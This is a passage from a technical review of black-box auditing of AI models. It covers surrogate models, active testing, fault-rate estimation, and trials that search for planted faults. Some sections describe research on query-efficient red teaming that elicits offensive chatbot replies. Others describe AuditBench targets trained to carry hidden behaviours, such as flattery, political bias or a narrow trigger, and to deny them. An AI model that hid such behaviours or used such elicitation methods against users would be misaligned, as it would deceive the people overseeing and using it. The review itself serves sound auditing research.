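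The bounds therefore did not hold for the one target that was clearly outside the family. The two trials also differ in task and in the size of the gap, so the mismatch between the models may not be the only cause. The search could also be a cause, because BAFA looks for the extreme surrogates by gradient descent, which can miss them even when the target belongs to the family and so make the interval too narrow.

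The team note that the true gap was usually slightly outside the bounds, by about 0.01 on average, and they recommend treating the interval as a rough guide to the uncertainty when surrogate and target are mismatched. But 0.01 is between a fifth and a half of the gap they were measuring. The interval's width was also less correlated with the actual error on this target (0.44) than on the hate-speech classifier (0.74). An auditor of a commercial model should not report such an interval as a range that contains the true gap.

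Ajarra and Basu found a similar dependence when they tested audits that try to reconstruct the whole target. If the target was on the auditor's finite list of candidate models and the audit identified it, the audit estimated the fairness gap with essentially no error. When the provider could falsify answers with a probability of up to 40%, these audits' error rose to 0.074 on the COMPAS data, and the provider hid the unfairness in a fifth of the runs. Ajarra and Basu's own method repeats queries and takes the most common answer. Under the same attack, its error rose only from 0.019 to 0.021.

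Each BAFA audit also takes about four to six hours of computing on a single graphics processor. That is worthwhile if the provider limits queries, but if they are cheap and unlimited, an auditor could send GPT-4.1-mini the extra 1,400 queries and avoid relying on the bounds.

### Active testing and its weights

BAFA always sends the texts with the most disagreement, so most texts have no chance of being picked in a given round, and the answers cannot give an unbiased estimate without using the surrogates. *Active testing* avoids this by drawing inputs at random with unequal but known probabilities. *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (Berrada, Kossen and colleagues, 2025) used it to estimate a language model's average loss over a pool of inputs.

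In their setting, the scarce resource is the correct label, which may require an expert, and queries to the target are affordable. The surrogate's main job is therefore to predict the correct labels. It is a language model with a few dozen labelled examples in its prompt, and the team never retrain it. With π(y | x) for the probability that the surrogate gives to label y, and f(x) for the target's prediction, each input gets the score

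a(x) = Σ_y π(y | x) · loss(f(x), y)

This is the target's expected loss, calculated using the surrogate's probabilities for each label. Suppose the target assigns a 95% probability to a film review being positive. If the surrogate assigns the same probability, the expected logarithmic loss is 0.20. If the surrogate assigns 50%, the expected loss is 1.52, so the method is nearly eight times as likely to pick that review for labelling.

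A plain average over the chosen inputs would make the target look worse than it is, because the method favours inputs where it expects mistakes. To correct this, each loss gets a weight that shrinks as the probability of picking the input grows. The principle is easiest to see if the auditor draws M inputs from a pool of N and may draw the same one twice. With q_i for the probability of drawing input i, the estimate is

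estimate = (1/M) · Σ loss_i / (N · q_i), summed over the inputs drawn

On average, each draw contributes

Σ q_i · loss_i / (N · q_i) = (1/N) · Σ loss_i, summed over the whole pool

The selection probabilities cancel, leaving the true average loss. The surrogate affects the estimate only through those probabilities. A bad surrogate therefore makes the estimate less precise but does not bias it, as long as every input has some chance of being selected.

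Berrada and colleagues never label the same input twice, which changes the weight for the m-th draw to

v_m = 1 + (N − M)/(N − m) · ( 1/((N − m + 1) · q_m) − 1 )

If all the remaining inputs are equally likely, q_m is 1/(N − m + 1) and the weight is 1. When the pool is large, an input twice as likely gets a weight of about one half. To keep the weights from becoming too large, the team raised any probability below a tenth of the uniform value to that threshold, which limits the weights to about ten.

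The tests used Llama 2 models with 7 and 70 billion parameters, four text classification datasets and up to 400 labels. Active testing reduced the squared error of the estimate by 32% in the median case, compared with uniform sampling. Squared error is roughly inversely proportional to the number of labels, so this reduction has about the same effect as 47% more labels. The surrogate could be much smaller than the target, as the 7-billion-parameter model worked well for testing the 70-billion-parameter one.

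A variant of the method is more useful for an auditor with a limited query budget. The standard version needs the target's prediction for every input in the pool to calculate the scores. Berrada and colleagues also tried using the surrogate's own predictions instead, so the method picks inputs the surrogate is uncertain about and queries the target only on those. With a pool of 10,000 inputs and a budget of 200, this takes 200 queries instead of 10,000. The variant still chose inputs well when a 7-billion-parameter surrogate stood in for the 70-billion-parameter target. The weights protect this variant too, because they do not depend on where the probabilities came from.

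### How an unbiased estimate can still go wrong

An unbiased estimate is right on average over many audits, but an auditor usually runs only one. On a set of film-review sentences, active testing with the 70-billion-parameter model as both surrogate and target had 3.4 times the squared error of uniform sampling when each used 400 labels.

Berrada and colleagues traced the failure to wrong labels in the dataset. Of the 45 sentences on which the target had the highest loss, 75% were mislabeled, and the problem disappeared when they removed the 136 sentences with the highest losses. A few mislabeled sentences can distort the estimate this much because of how the method weights them. When the surrogate and target both predict "positive" for a clearly positive review, the predicted loss is close to zero, so the method rarely picks that sentence. If the recorded label is "negative", the actual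 loss is very large, and when the sentence does get picked, that loss is multiplied by a large weight. Most runs therefore come out slightly too low and a few come out far too high. The weaker 7-billion-parameter surrogate, which was less confident, did not cause this failure.

A real fault that the surrogate does not predict would produce a very large weighted loss, just as a wrong label would. An auditor who gets such a loss should check the label first, but should not discard the case merely because it is surprising.

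An uninformative surrogate usually does little harm. Berrada and colleagues tried a one-billion-parameter surrogate that was no better than guessing on a hard multiple-choice test, and the resulting estimates were about as good as those from uniform sampling. A surrogate that is informative in some places and wrong in others can do worse than uniform sampling. *Prediction-Powered Active Testing* (Ashouritaklimi, Kilian and colleagues, 2026) reports that uniform sampling beat the same weighted method on two sets of photographs, probably because the surrogate predicted the classifier's losses poorly.

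Their remedy is to use a second model's predictions to make the losses less variable before weighting them. Let p_i be the loss on input i if the second model's label were correct, and P the average of p_i over the whole pool. The auditor then applies the weights to

loss_i − λ · (p_i − P)

where λ sets the strength of the correction. The subtracted term averages zero over the pool, so for any fixed λ it does not bias the estimate. If the second model predicts the losses well, what remains varies little from one input to the next, and a mistaken weight matters less. At the best value of λ, the variance falls by a share ρ², where ρ is the correlation between the original estimate and the correction. A correlation of 0.8 would remove 64% of it. This is the same kind of correction that an auditor of a loan model can make by measuring a surrogate's average error on a random sample, combined with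 a deliberate choice of inputs.

In tests on tabular data and photographs, this method nearly always had a lower error than both uniform sampling and ordinary active testing. Ashouritaklimi and colleagues also derived confidence intervals for it, which become accurate as the number of labels grows. They also tested a method that fills in the missing losses from the surrogate and averages them. That method was sometimes the most accurate with very few labels, but its bias remained as labels were added.

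### Extending the method to generated text

A classifier gives the auditor a probability for each possible label, but a language model that writes out its reasoning can express the same answer in many ways. In *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that the weighted method did no better than uniform sampling on such models, even when they measured uncertainty by the meaning of the answers instead of their wording. They attribute this to the individual weights, which become very large wherever the surrogate is confident and the target is not.

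They therefore sort the questions into a few groups, called *strata*, and sample at random within each.

1. The surrogate answers every question ten times. The method groups answers with the same meaning and calculates the *semantic entropy*, −Σ p_c · log p_c, where p_c is the share of answers with meaning c. It is zero if all ten agree.
2. Questions with zero entropy form one stratum. The rest go into four strata of equal size, from low entropy to high.
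3. The method divides the labels among the strata, giving more to those where the surrogate's answers vary more.
4. The final estimate is the average loss in each stratum, weighted by the stratum's share of the pool.

Step 3 approximates a rule known as *Neyman allocation*. If stratum h contains N_h questions and the target's loss within it has a standard deviation of σ_h, the most precise estimate comes from giving it a number of labels proportional to

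N_h · σ_h

The auditor does not know σ_h, so Liu and colleagues estimate it from the surrogate. They use √(r_h(1 − r_h)) + 0.75, where r_h is the average share of the ten answers that agree with the most common one. The constant limits how unevenly they sample. The square root is never more than 0.5, so a question in the most uncertain stratum is at most 1.67 times as likely to be picked as one in the least uncertain. The estimate is unbiased however the surrogate sorts the questions, as long as every stratum gets at least one label.

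With 70 labels, the method reduced the squared error by up to 28% compared with uniform sampling. On four benchmarks, it matched the precision of uniform sampling with 15% to 28% fewer labels, averaging 22.9% fewer. In one case, GPT-5.4 Nano served as the surrogate for GPT-5.4 on graduate-level science questions, and 22 labels gave the same precision as 30 uniformly sampled ones.

A better way of dividing the labels among the strata would add little. In a detailed test on one benchmark, the method's squared error averaged 83.7% of that of uniform sampling. Dividing the labels using the target's true standard deviations, which no auditor would have, lowered this only to 82.8%. Larger savings would require a surrogate that better predicts where the target fails, so that the strata separate the target's right and wrong answers more cleanly. The experiments cover only questions with a definite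 answer that a program can extract, so they do not show what the method would save on open-ended replies.

### Finding faults and measuring how common they are

Suppose an auditor has a pool of 10,000 prompts and the target fails on 100 of them, a fault rate of 1%. A surrogate flags 1,000 prompts as risky, and these contain 60 of the faults. The fault rate is 6% among flagged prompts and 0.44% among the other 9,000. The auditor can make 200 queries.

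Flagged prompts make up a tenth of the pool. With p₁ and p₂ for the shares of faults found in the flagged and unflagged samples, and n₁ and n₂ for the numbers of queries, the estimated fault rate and its standard error are

rate = 0.1 · p₁ + 0.9 · p₂

standard error = √( 0.1² · p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + 0.9² · p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂ )

Neyman allocation gives the best split for measuring the rate, dividing queries in proportion to each stratum's size times its standard deviation. The standard deviation is 0.237 for flagged prompts and 0.067 for unflagged ones, so the products are about 237 and 599, and 28% of the queries, or 57, go to flagged prompts.

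The table compares four ways of using the 200 queries. Its last column shows the standard error if the flags are worthless, so that flagged and unflagged prompts both have a fault rate of 1%.

| Plan | Flagged queries | Unflagged queries | Faults found on average | Standard error (percentage points) | Standard error if the flags are worthless |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform sampling | about 20 | about 180 | 2.0 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
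| Best split for measuring | 57 | 143 | 4.1 | 0.59 | 0.76 |
| Even split | 100 | 100 | 6.4 | 0.64 | 0.90 |
| Flagged prompts only | 200 | 0 | 12.0 | – | – |

An auditor who wants examples of the fault should send only flagged prompts and can expect to find 12. But those queries provide no information about the other 9,000 prompts, which contain 40 of the faults. If the auditor reported the share of faults among the queries as the fault rate, the result would be 6%, six times the true figure.

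The best split for measuring finds only a third as many faults, because most of its queries go to prompts that the surrogate predicts to be safe. Its squared error is 29% lower than that of uniform sampling, close to the savings in the two language-model studies. But its standard error is still 0.59 percentage points on a rate of 1%, so 200 queries are too few to measure a rare fault precisely, however the auditor divides them.

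The estimate can also mislead in the same way as the one spoiled by wrong labels. With the best split, there is a 53% chance that the 143 unflagged queries reveal no faults, in which case the estimate comes from the flagged prompts alone and averages about 0.6%. Finding a single unflagged fault would add 0.63 percentage points. An auditor who finds no faults among the 143 should report that up to about 2% of the unflagged prompts could still be faulty, not that the surrogate flagged every fault.

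The example assumes that fitting the surrogate took no queries. The best split improves precision as much as about 83 extra uniform queries would, so an auditor who needs more than that to fit the surrogate would measure the rate better without one. With 700 uniform queries, for example, the standard error would be 0.38 points. *Surrogate-Guided Adaptive Importance Sampling for Failure Probability Estimation* (2026) notes that the queries used to fit a surrogate are mostly of no further use for estimating a rare failure rate, because few of them are likely to fall where the failures are. If the auditor drew them at random, they can still count towards the estimate.

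For much rarer faults, *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) concentrates its sampling on the kinds of question a language model tends to fail, refines that focus as failures turn up, and weights the results to correct for the uneven sampling. It also draws some queries from the ordinary distribution, which caps the weights. If a tenth of the queries are drawn this way, no result can count for more than ten times its normal weight. Finding failures is a different task from measuring how likely they are, as *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) also stresses.

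An auditor who needs both examples of faults and an estimate of their rate might choose the even split. If the flags are good, it finds three times as many faults as uniform sampling and measures the rate slightly better. If the flags are worthless, it finds no more faults than uniform sampling, and its standard error is 0.90 points, compared with 0.70 for uniform sampling.

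## Trial audits that search for unknown faults

An auditor who does not know what is wrong with a target has no quantity to estimate, so they have to search for faults. To measure how well a search method works, researchers plant faults in models, hide them from the auditor and count how many the auditor finds.

### A blinded test on clinical models

*Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* describes such a test from November 2026. Two researchers trained models on the records of 19,435 stroke patients. Some models predicted death within six months, and others predicted death or dependency at six months. Each model used 25 facts about the patient, such as age, blood pressure and level of consciousness. For each outcome, the researchers trained a logistic regression, an explainable boosting machine (which adds up a separate curve for each input), a set of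 gradient-boosted decision trees and a neural network.

They then made three flawed copies of each of these eight models, which gave 32 models in all. Each copy had one of three kinds of flaw:

- The model underrates the risk of one group, such as women who have lost half their field of vision. The researchers subtracted 1.0 from the group's log-odds, which turns a risk of 50% into 27%.
- A known risk factor, such as drowsiness, has its effect reversed.
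- The predicted risk jumps or drops at an arbitrary point, such as the age of 69.

GPT-6 Astra, a language model from OpenAI, audited each model in three sessions. It could write code that requested the model's log-odds for invented patients, but it could not see the model itself. The prompt listed the three kinds of problem but contained no mention of planted flaws. At the end of each session, GPT-6 Astra had to return a surrogate and a list of problems, which a program judged by rules fixed in advance.

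The surrogates were long formulas, with a median of 128 terms. On later patients, they explained an average of 97.6% of the variation in the targets' log-odds (R²). An analyst's surrogates, which had only 42 terms, explained 95.9%.

| Audited model | R², GPT-6 Astra's surrogates | R², analyst's surrogates | Planted flaws found | Problems reported per session |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.995 | 0.988 | 5 of 6 | 1.5 |
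| Explainable boosting machine | 0.990 | 0.973 | 6 of 6 | 22.5 |
| Gradient-boosted trees | 0.977 | 0.948 | 6 of 6 | 19.0 |
| Neural network | 0.941 | 0.925 | 6 of 6 | 4.1 |

GPT-6 Astra found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 sessions. The three sessions on each model always had the same outcome, so the result is better counted as 23 of 24 models, with a 95% confidence interval of 80% to 99%.

There is no sign that GPT-6 Astra found flaws more often when its surrogates were more faithful. It found every flaw in the neural networks, where its surrogates were least faithful, and its only miss was in a logistic regression, where they were most faithful. One miss is too few to measure a relationship. The missed flaw was the smallest of the planted reversals, and it made the model treat a visuospatial disorder, which affects the perception of where things are, as slightly lowering the risk of death.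 This changed the log-odds of 18% of patients by 0.58, so a surrogate without the flaw would have been wrong by about 0.10 on average. The average error across the eight logistic regressions was only 0.010, so even if the other seven surrogates had been perfect, the error on this model could not have been much above 0.08. The surrogate therefore probably contained most of the reversed effect, but GPT-6 Astra did not list it as a problem.

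### False alarms and easier ways to find the same flaws

GPT-6 Astra also reported many other problems. Of the 1,089 reports that the program could check, 60% failed. Most of these failures described something real that was too small to meet the threshold or was true of only some patients. The other 164 failures, 15% of all checkable reports, described problems that the program could not find in the model at all.

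The order of the list was useful only when the model had a planted flaw. The planted flaw came first in 68 of the 69 successful sessions. On models with no planted flaw, 21 of 24 sessions still listed at least one problem, and the first one passed the check in only six. An auditor who does not know whether a model has a flaw therefore has to test even the top item, though this takes little effort with black-box access to a model this small.

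The researchers wrote a simple script to look for the flaws, and it found all 24. The script had an unfair advantage, because they knew the three kinds of flaw when they wrote it and gave it a list of established risk factors. But GPT-6 Astra's prompt also named the three kinds, so the test does not show how well a language model would find a kind of flaw it had not been told about.

Access to the weights made little difference to fidelity. The researchers ran extra sessions with the weights available for the two neural networks without planted flaws, and the mean R² was 0.951, compared with 0.947 from queries alone. They did not do this for any flawed model, so the comparison does not show whether the weights would help an auditor find faults.

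The test also set no limit on queries. A session used a median of 12 calls to the tool, but one call could request predictions for a large batch of patients. The targets were small models that took 25 inputs and returned exact log-odds, which made them much easier to audit than a language model that returns text.

### Better predictions and more failures

The DreamTest experiments with parking, humanoid and driving agents offer more evidence on whether a better surrogate finds more faults. Xu and colleagues counted the new failures each method found in 50 simulator runs and measured how well each surrogate ranked failing set-ups above passing ones. DreamTest's ranking score beat the next-best surrogate's by 97% on parking, 12% on the humanoid and 39% on driving. The corresponding gains in new failures were 29%, 22% and 79%. Ranking improved most on parking, but the gain in failures found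 was much smaller there than on driving.

Results also depended on how the search used the surrogate. On the driving task, ranking a fresh pool of set-ups by DreamTest's predictions found an average of 12.2 new failures. A genetic algorithm that used the same predictions but started from known failures found only 3.8, because it used much of its test budget repeating those failures.

Having a surrogate helped greatly. On parking, the best DreamTest search found 14.5 new failures, while random testing and a direct search that ran every candidate in the simulator each found 0.5. However, the surrogates had an advantage because they drew on the agents' training logs.

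### Flagging an agent's likely mistakes

A surrogate can also search through what a target has already done, which takes no new queries. In *Proxy Confidence*, Zhao, Pandey and Misra (2026) used open models, mainly Qwen3-32B, to flag likely mistakes by AI agents that call software functions, operate apps, write code and query databases. They gave the surrogates no extra training. They studied five unnamed agents, of which two were different sizes of a widely used closed model and three were open models.

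The stand-in reads the same instructions as the agent, together with the action the agent proposes. Zhao and colleagues then measure its confidence in two main ways. For a *verdict*, they ask the stand-in whether the action is correct and compare the probabilities of "yes" and "no". For a *likelihood*, they take the probability that the stand-in gives to the values the agent filled in, such as the amount of a refund. Common values get a high likelihood whatever the user asked for, so one version subtracts the score that the same values get when the request is missing:

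log P(values | request and context) − log P(values | context alone)

The table shows the AUC of each confidence score for one of the closed agents. Here, AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen correct action scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one.

| Task | Stand-in's verdict | Stand-in's likelihood | Agent's own stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating apps (AppWorld) | 0.894 | – | 0.788 |
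| Calling functions (BFCL) | 0.733 | 0.633 | 0.703 |
| Nested function calls (NESTFUL) | 0.594 | 0.643 | 0.620 |
| Function calls with a required detail missing (BFCL) | 0.517 | 0.573 | 0.528 |

Over five sets of tasks, the verdict beat the agent's stated confidence by only 0.022 on average. The gap was much wider on hard programming problems (0.825 against 0.598), though there Zhao and colleagues used a larger open model as the stand-in. Another common check, asking the agent again to see whether it repeats its answer, did not work well on the closed agents because they gave an identical answer 94% to 96% of the time, whether or not it was right.

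The most relevant result for an auditor is that the stand-in's scores helped choose what to check when only a few checks were possible. Zhao and colleagues corrupted one function call in each sequence and allowed a review of one call per sequence. On one set of tasks, choosing the call with the stand-in's scores led to a repair 92% of the time, compared with 42% for a random choice. On another set, the figures were 65% and 40%.

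The stand-in's verdict was close to guessing when a required detail was missing. If an agent's mistake is an omission, there may be no action to score. On database queries, and on BFCL for the three open agents, the verdict did only about as well as the agent's own stated confidence.

On some tasks, the most common value was wrong, so a high likelihood indicated a wrong action. Zhao and colleagues therefore use actions already marked right or wrong to learn whether a high likelihood indicates a right or a wrong action, and they warn against applying the result to a different kind of task. An auditor looking for an unknown fault may have no marked examples of it to learn from.

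They also tried showing the scores to the agent while it worked. On app tasks, the scores raised the agent's success rate from 59.5% to 73.1%, but random numbers raised it to 72.7%, so without that comparison the surrogate would have seemed to help much more than it did. On command-line tasks the scores did help. The agent succeeded 51.8% of the time with them, 44.0% with random numbers and 39.9% with no numbers.

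### Correcting a surrogate after real tests

Engineers who test automated vehicles have a similar problem. Crashes are so rare that ordinary driving reveals few of them, and the engineers may have no model of the vehicle they are testing. Feng, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Scenario Library Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles, Part I*, therefore select critical scenarios by combining how often a scenario occurs with how difficult it is. They estimate the difficulty with a surrogate driver. With P(x) for the frequency of scenario x and P(crash of surrogate | x) for the chance that the surrogate crashes in it, the score is

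P(x) · P(crash of surrogate | x)

The real vehicle may brake later or sooner than the surrogate, so the resulting library can include harmless scenarios and leave out dangerous ones. In a sequel, *Testing Scenario Library Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Feng, Feng and colleagues, 2020), the team added a step that corrects the surrogate. After each test, they fit a statistical model to the difference

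d(x) = P(crash of vehicle | x) − P(crash of surrogate | x)

and add the estimated difference to the surrogate's predictions.

The trial used cases where another car cuts in front of the vehicle under test. The distance between the cars and the difference in their speeds defined each case, and a grid of these values gave 3,420 scenarios. The scenario frequencies came from 414,770 recorded cut-ins. The surrogate was a standard model of a human driver, and the vehicle under test had adaptive cruise control and automatic emergency braking.

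The adaptive method used 50 initial tests, 50 more that it chose one at a time, and about 21 to estimate the crash rate with the corrected library. Together, these tests gave the same precision as 2,090 tests with the uncorrected library, or about 190,000 tests that sampled cut-ins as they occur on the road. The method uses about half of the initial tests on random scenarios outside the library, because only tests there can reveal a danger that the surrogate missed. Feng and colleagues note that no search for these missed scenarios is better than a random one without some information about where they lie.

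The "vehicle" was a computer model, and 100 tests reveal a lot about a two-dimensional grid. Feng and colleagues leave more complex scenarios as an open problem, and the space of possible prompts is vastly more complex. Still, an auditor could borrow the correction step. The auditor would start with a public stand-in, rather than fit a surrogate from nothing, and use the query budget to learn where the target differs from the stand-in.

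### Bayesian optimisation on language models

*Bayesian optimisation* is a general method for choosing each test in the light of earlier results. The surrogate is usually a *Gaussian process*, a statistical model that gives every input a predicted score and an uncertainty. The uncertainty is small near inputs already tested and large elsewhere. A common rule picks the input with the largest expected improvement:

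EI(x) = E[ max(f(x) − f⁺, 0) ]

Here f(x) is the unknown score of input x and f⁺ is the score to beat. Suppose a reply counts as offensive if its score is above 0. The surrogate predicts −0.1 for one prompt, with an uncertainty of 0.05, and −0.3 for another, with an uncertainty of 0.4. The expected improvement over 0 is 0.0004 for the first prompt and 0.052 for the second, so the rule picks the second even though its predicted score is lower.

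*Query-Efficient Black-Box Red Teaming via Bayesian Optimization* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2023) used this method to find prompts that make chatbots give offensive replies. The surrogate predicts only the offensiveness score of the reply, which is much easier than copying the target's text. The search also favours prompts unlike those that have already worked. One version picks prompts from a large pool, and another also replaces some of their words.

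The table gives the share of queries that produced an offensive reply. BlenderBot-3B is an early open chatbot, and the other two targets are chatbots built on GPT-3.5.

| Method | BlenderBot-3B, 20,000 queries | Marv, 5,000 queries | Friend chat, 5,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random prompts from the pool | 0.8% | 35.5% | 10.7% |
| Surrogate picks prompts | 10.3% | 76.3% | 40.4% |
| The most offensive prompts, no surrogate | 7.8% | 85.4% | 40.8% |
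| Surrogate that also uses the prompt's offensiveness | 12.4% | 88.1% | 52.5% |
| Fine-tuned language model writes prompts | 12.0% | 57.4% | 30.5% |
| Surrogate picks and edits prompts | 39.1% | 82.8% | 64.2% |

The surrogate greatly outperformed random prompts. But on the two GPT-3.5 chatbots, sending the most offensive prompts in the pool did at least as well as the basic surrogate and required no model fitting. Combining the two methods or editing the prompts gave a clear advantage. The fine-tuned language model did worse than the editing search, even though it had learned from the target's replies to the entire pool. Lee and colleagues did not count those queries towards its limit.

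The targets are old, but later work supports the same conclusion. *Where World Models Break* (2026) compares methods of searching 12,016 inputs for failures in world models, which are networks that predict how an environment will change. Each search used 64 queries. Random search reached a chosen failure score in 10.9% of runs, a standard form of Bayesian optimisation in 40.6%, and the paper's own method in 54.7%.

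For current language models, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *ProEval*, start the surrogate from other models' results. If several models tend to fail the same two questions, a failure by the target on one makes a failure on the other more likely. With μ(x) for the predicted severity of a failure, σ(x) for its uncertainty and β for how much weight the uncertainty gets, the method treats an input as a possible failure when

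μ(x) + β · σ(x) ≥ λ

where λ is the severity that counts as failing. A language model then writes new test inputs based on the difficult ones. Huang and colleagues report failure rates two to five times those of other methods in which a language model writes the tests. Since the surrogate starts with faults that other models have, it probably helps least with a fault unique to the target.

All these searches need a score to predict. Lee and colleagues knew they were looking for offensive replies, and benchmark questions have correct answers, so the choice of score was clear in both cases. An auditor who does not know what kind of fault to expect cannot tell which score to use.

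### Direct search by AI investigators

An AI investigator can read a reply, form a guess and write the next prompt without choosing a score in advance. This is a more flexible version of the direct search that Ponce and colleagues ran on live neurons.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) provides 56 targets for such investigators, all built from the open model Llama 3.3 70B. Each target has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. The team instilled each behaviour in some targets with example conversations and in others with documents describing it, and used two methods to train the targets not to admit to it.

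The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, could write up to 25,000 tokens while questioning a target, then had to make ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. An investigation succeeded if any guess was right. The team ran 16 investigations for each combination of target and tools.

Investigations that used only ordinary chat succeeded 35.5% of the time. The three best tools all used a helper model to write many varied prompts, then sent them to the target at once. The first had the target continue raw text outside the chat format (58.0%), the second had it write the user's next message (53.2%), and the third forced the opening words of its reply (51.6%). Without the helper model, the same three techniques were no better than chat. Tools that read or altered the target's internals helped on some targets but did worse overall than the best black-box tools.

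One target gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and behaved normally with everyone else. A surrogate fitted to ordinary conversations would almost certainly miss such a narrow trigger. But when the target had to write the user's side of the conversation, it wrote messages from users who said they worked at Anthropic. The investigator followed up on this clue and identified the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 attempts, depending on how the team had instilled it. Finding the clue did not require a search for high scores, because it was in the target's own outputs.

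Direct search also has limits. The hardest targets had learned the behaviour from example conversations and had the stronger training against admitting it. On these, success averaged 22.2%, and no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. The benchmark's score also does not count wrong guesses, and every investigation produces many. The team planted each behaviour with a narrow round of training, so the targets may be easier to audit than a model whose fault arose by itself.

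Extra information sometimes made the investigator less successful. Its success rate fell to 30.9% when it could read summaries of another auditing program's conversations with the target. It sent about a third as many probes of its own, and in half of these investigations it used them to test ideas from the summaries. Suggestions from a surrogate could distract an investigator in the same way.

Earlier agents at MIT's computer science laboratory, CSAIL, had a related weakness. The laboratory's *AI agents help explain other AI systems* describes how an agent designs inputs to work out what an artificial "neuron" does. If the neuron responds more to "car" than to "tree" or "happiness", the agent might try planes and boats next. The agents failed to describe almost half of the test functions accurately, probably because they sampled too little where the behaviour was irregular. They did significantly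 better when the researchers gave them relevant inputs to start from.

A later agent, MAIA, starts with the images that most strongly activate a neuron and then edits them, for example by adding a bow tie to a face. According to MIT CSAIL's *MIT researchers advance automated interpretability in AI models*, MAIA found that an image classifier was likely to mislabel black labradors. It also sometimes wrongly confirmed its first guess or drew conclusions from too little evidence. These agents date from 2023 and 2024, and current models are far more capable. But the benefit of good starting inputs suggests that the two approaches could be combined: a surrogate could be used to find those inputs, and an investigator could then choose what to test next.

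### The missing comparison

No published study appears to have compared a surrogate-guided search with an AI investigator on the same large language model using the same number of queries. Lee and colleagues set query limits, but they did not compare their method with an investigator that chose each prompt after reading the last reply. The AuditBench trials had no surrogate, and Sheshadri and colleagues limited how much the investigator could write instead of how many queries it could send, so a tool that sends a batch of prompts may have done better partly because it sent more queries.

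The AuditBench targets would suit the missing experiment because they are public and their faults are known. The researchers would treat each target as a black box and give every method the same investigator model, the same writing limit and the same number of queries, say 300, 1,000 or 3,000. Queries for fitting a surrogate and for repeating prompts would count. There would be four methods:

1. The investigator questions the target directly, with a helper model to vary its prompts.
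2. The investigator spends part of the budget on fitting a surrogate, then uses it to choose probes from a large pool.
3. The investigator does the same, but someone has shuffled the surrogate's scores. This serves the same purpose as the random numbers in the agent experiment.
4. The investigator reads the target's replies to random prompts from the pool.

The surrogate could predict how much the target's reply differs from the original Llama model's, so the auditor would not have to guess the kind of fault first. This resembles the correction step in the vehicle tests. For a closed commercial target, the auditor would have to compare replies with those of the most similar public model, and many of the differences would be harmless.

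The trial should include targets without a planted fault, so that it can measure false alarms, as the clinical test did. It should also count kinds of failure, as *ProbeLLM* does, and not just individual prompts. Otherwise a method could score well by finding the same fault repeatedly. Some targets should have several faults, since a surrogate is most likely to be worth building when the auditor can use it for many questions.

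Even a trial with 56 targets would reveal only a large difference between the two methods. Suppose only the surrogate-guided method found the fault in 15 targets, and only direct search found it in 4. If the methods were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur about 2% of the time. A split of 10 to 4 would occur about 18% of the time, which is too often to conclude that one method is better. The 56 targets also share just 14 behaviours, so the real uncertainty would be greater than these percentages indicate.

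## Deployed systems and what their providers let an auditor do

The researchers who ran these trials controlled the target systems. The owner of a deployed system decides who can query it, what it returns and when it changes, and may refuse outside queries altogether. Tan, Caruana and colleagues (2017) showed in *Distill-and-Compare* how much an auditor can learn about a risk score without querying it.

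### An audit without queries

Their best-known target was COMPAS, a proprietary score from 1 to 10 for the risk that a defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica had obtained records from Broward County, Florida, through a public records request. The records contained each defendant's COMPAS score, some facts about them and, for most, whether they later reoffended.

Tan and colleagues fitted two models to these records. One was a surrogate, which learned to predict the COMPAS score. The other, the *outcome model*, learned to predict who actually reoffended. Both had the same transparent form, with a separate curve for each input and, in some versions, extra terms for pairs of inputs:

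prediction = h₀ + Σ h_i(x_i) + Σ h_ij(x_i, x_j)

Because each model adds its terms together, an auditor can subtract the outcome model's curve for age from the surrogate's. If the difference at age 19 is positive, the score rates 19-year-olds as riskier than the records justify. The team calculated confidence intervals for these differences to avoid mistaking noise for a real difference.

The first tests of the surrogate method used scores whose workings were at least partly known. One was a published rule for predicting whether a person stopped by New York police has a weapon. It gives three points for a suspicious object, one for sights or sounds of crime and one for a bulge in clothing. From 126,457 stops, the surrogate recovered all three values and gave zero to every other input. Another score came from the Chicago police, who had released 16 facts about each person and said their model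 used only eight. The surrogate gave no importance to the other eight, which included race and sex.

For COMPAS, the surrogate and the outcome model showed similar effects for previous offences and for age between 20 and 70. But the surrogate gave 18- and 19-year-olds low scores, while the outcome model put the youngest people at the highest risk. The surrogate also rated African Americans and women as riskier, and white people as less risky, than their recorded outcomes warranted. Tan and colleagues did not have to suspect these differences in advance, because the method compares the two models' curves for every input.

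### Inputs missing from the records

A surrogate can't learn the effect of an input the auditor doesn't have. Suppose COMPAS uses employment history, which helps predict reoffending, but the records leave it out. The surrogate and the outcome model will then tend to make large errors on the same people. Tan and colleagues therefore tested whether the sizes of the two models' errors were correlated. For COMPAS, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation was 0.10 to 0.13, which suggests the records lacked something important. For the other three scores, the correlation was close to zero.

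The surrogate's fidelity was also poor. Every type of model the team tried had a typical error of at least 2 points on the ten-point scale. If the scores were spread evenly from 1 to 10, an error that large would leave about half of their variation unexplained. More records would hardly have helped, since adding 3,000 people reduced the error only from 2.0 to 1.98.

The test detects only missing inputs that both affect the score and predict the outcome. If COMPAS relied on an input unrelated to reoffending, the outcome model would predict just as well without it, the errors would not be correlated, and an auditor using the test would miss the input.

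The audit therefore could not establish that COMPAS uses race as an input. If a missing input is correlated with race, the surrogate will attribute its effect to race. Tan and colleagues suggest other explanations for the differences they found. The records contained few people in some groups (only 0.5% were over 70), and COMPAS may be too simple to capture how inputs combine. The recorded outcomes may also reflect past discrimination. Without query access, the auditors could not submit two defendants who differed only in race and compare their scores, so the surrogate was their only evidence of how COMPAS treats each input.

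### What the interfaces return

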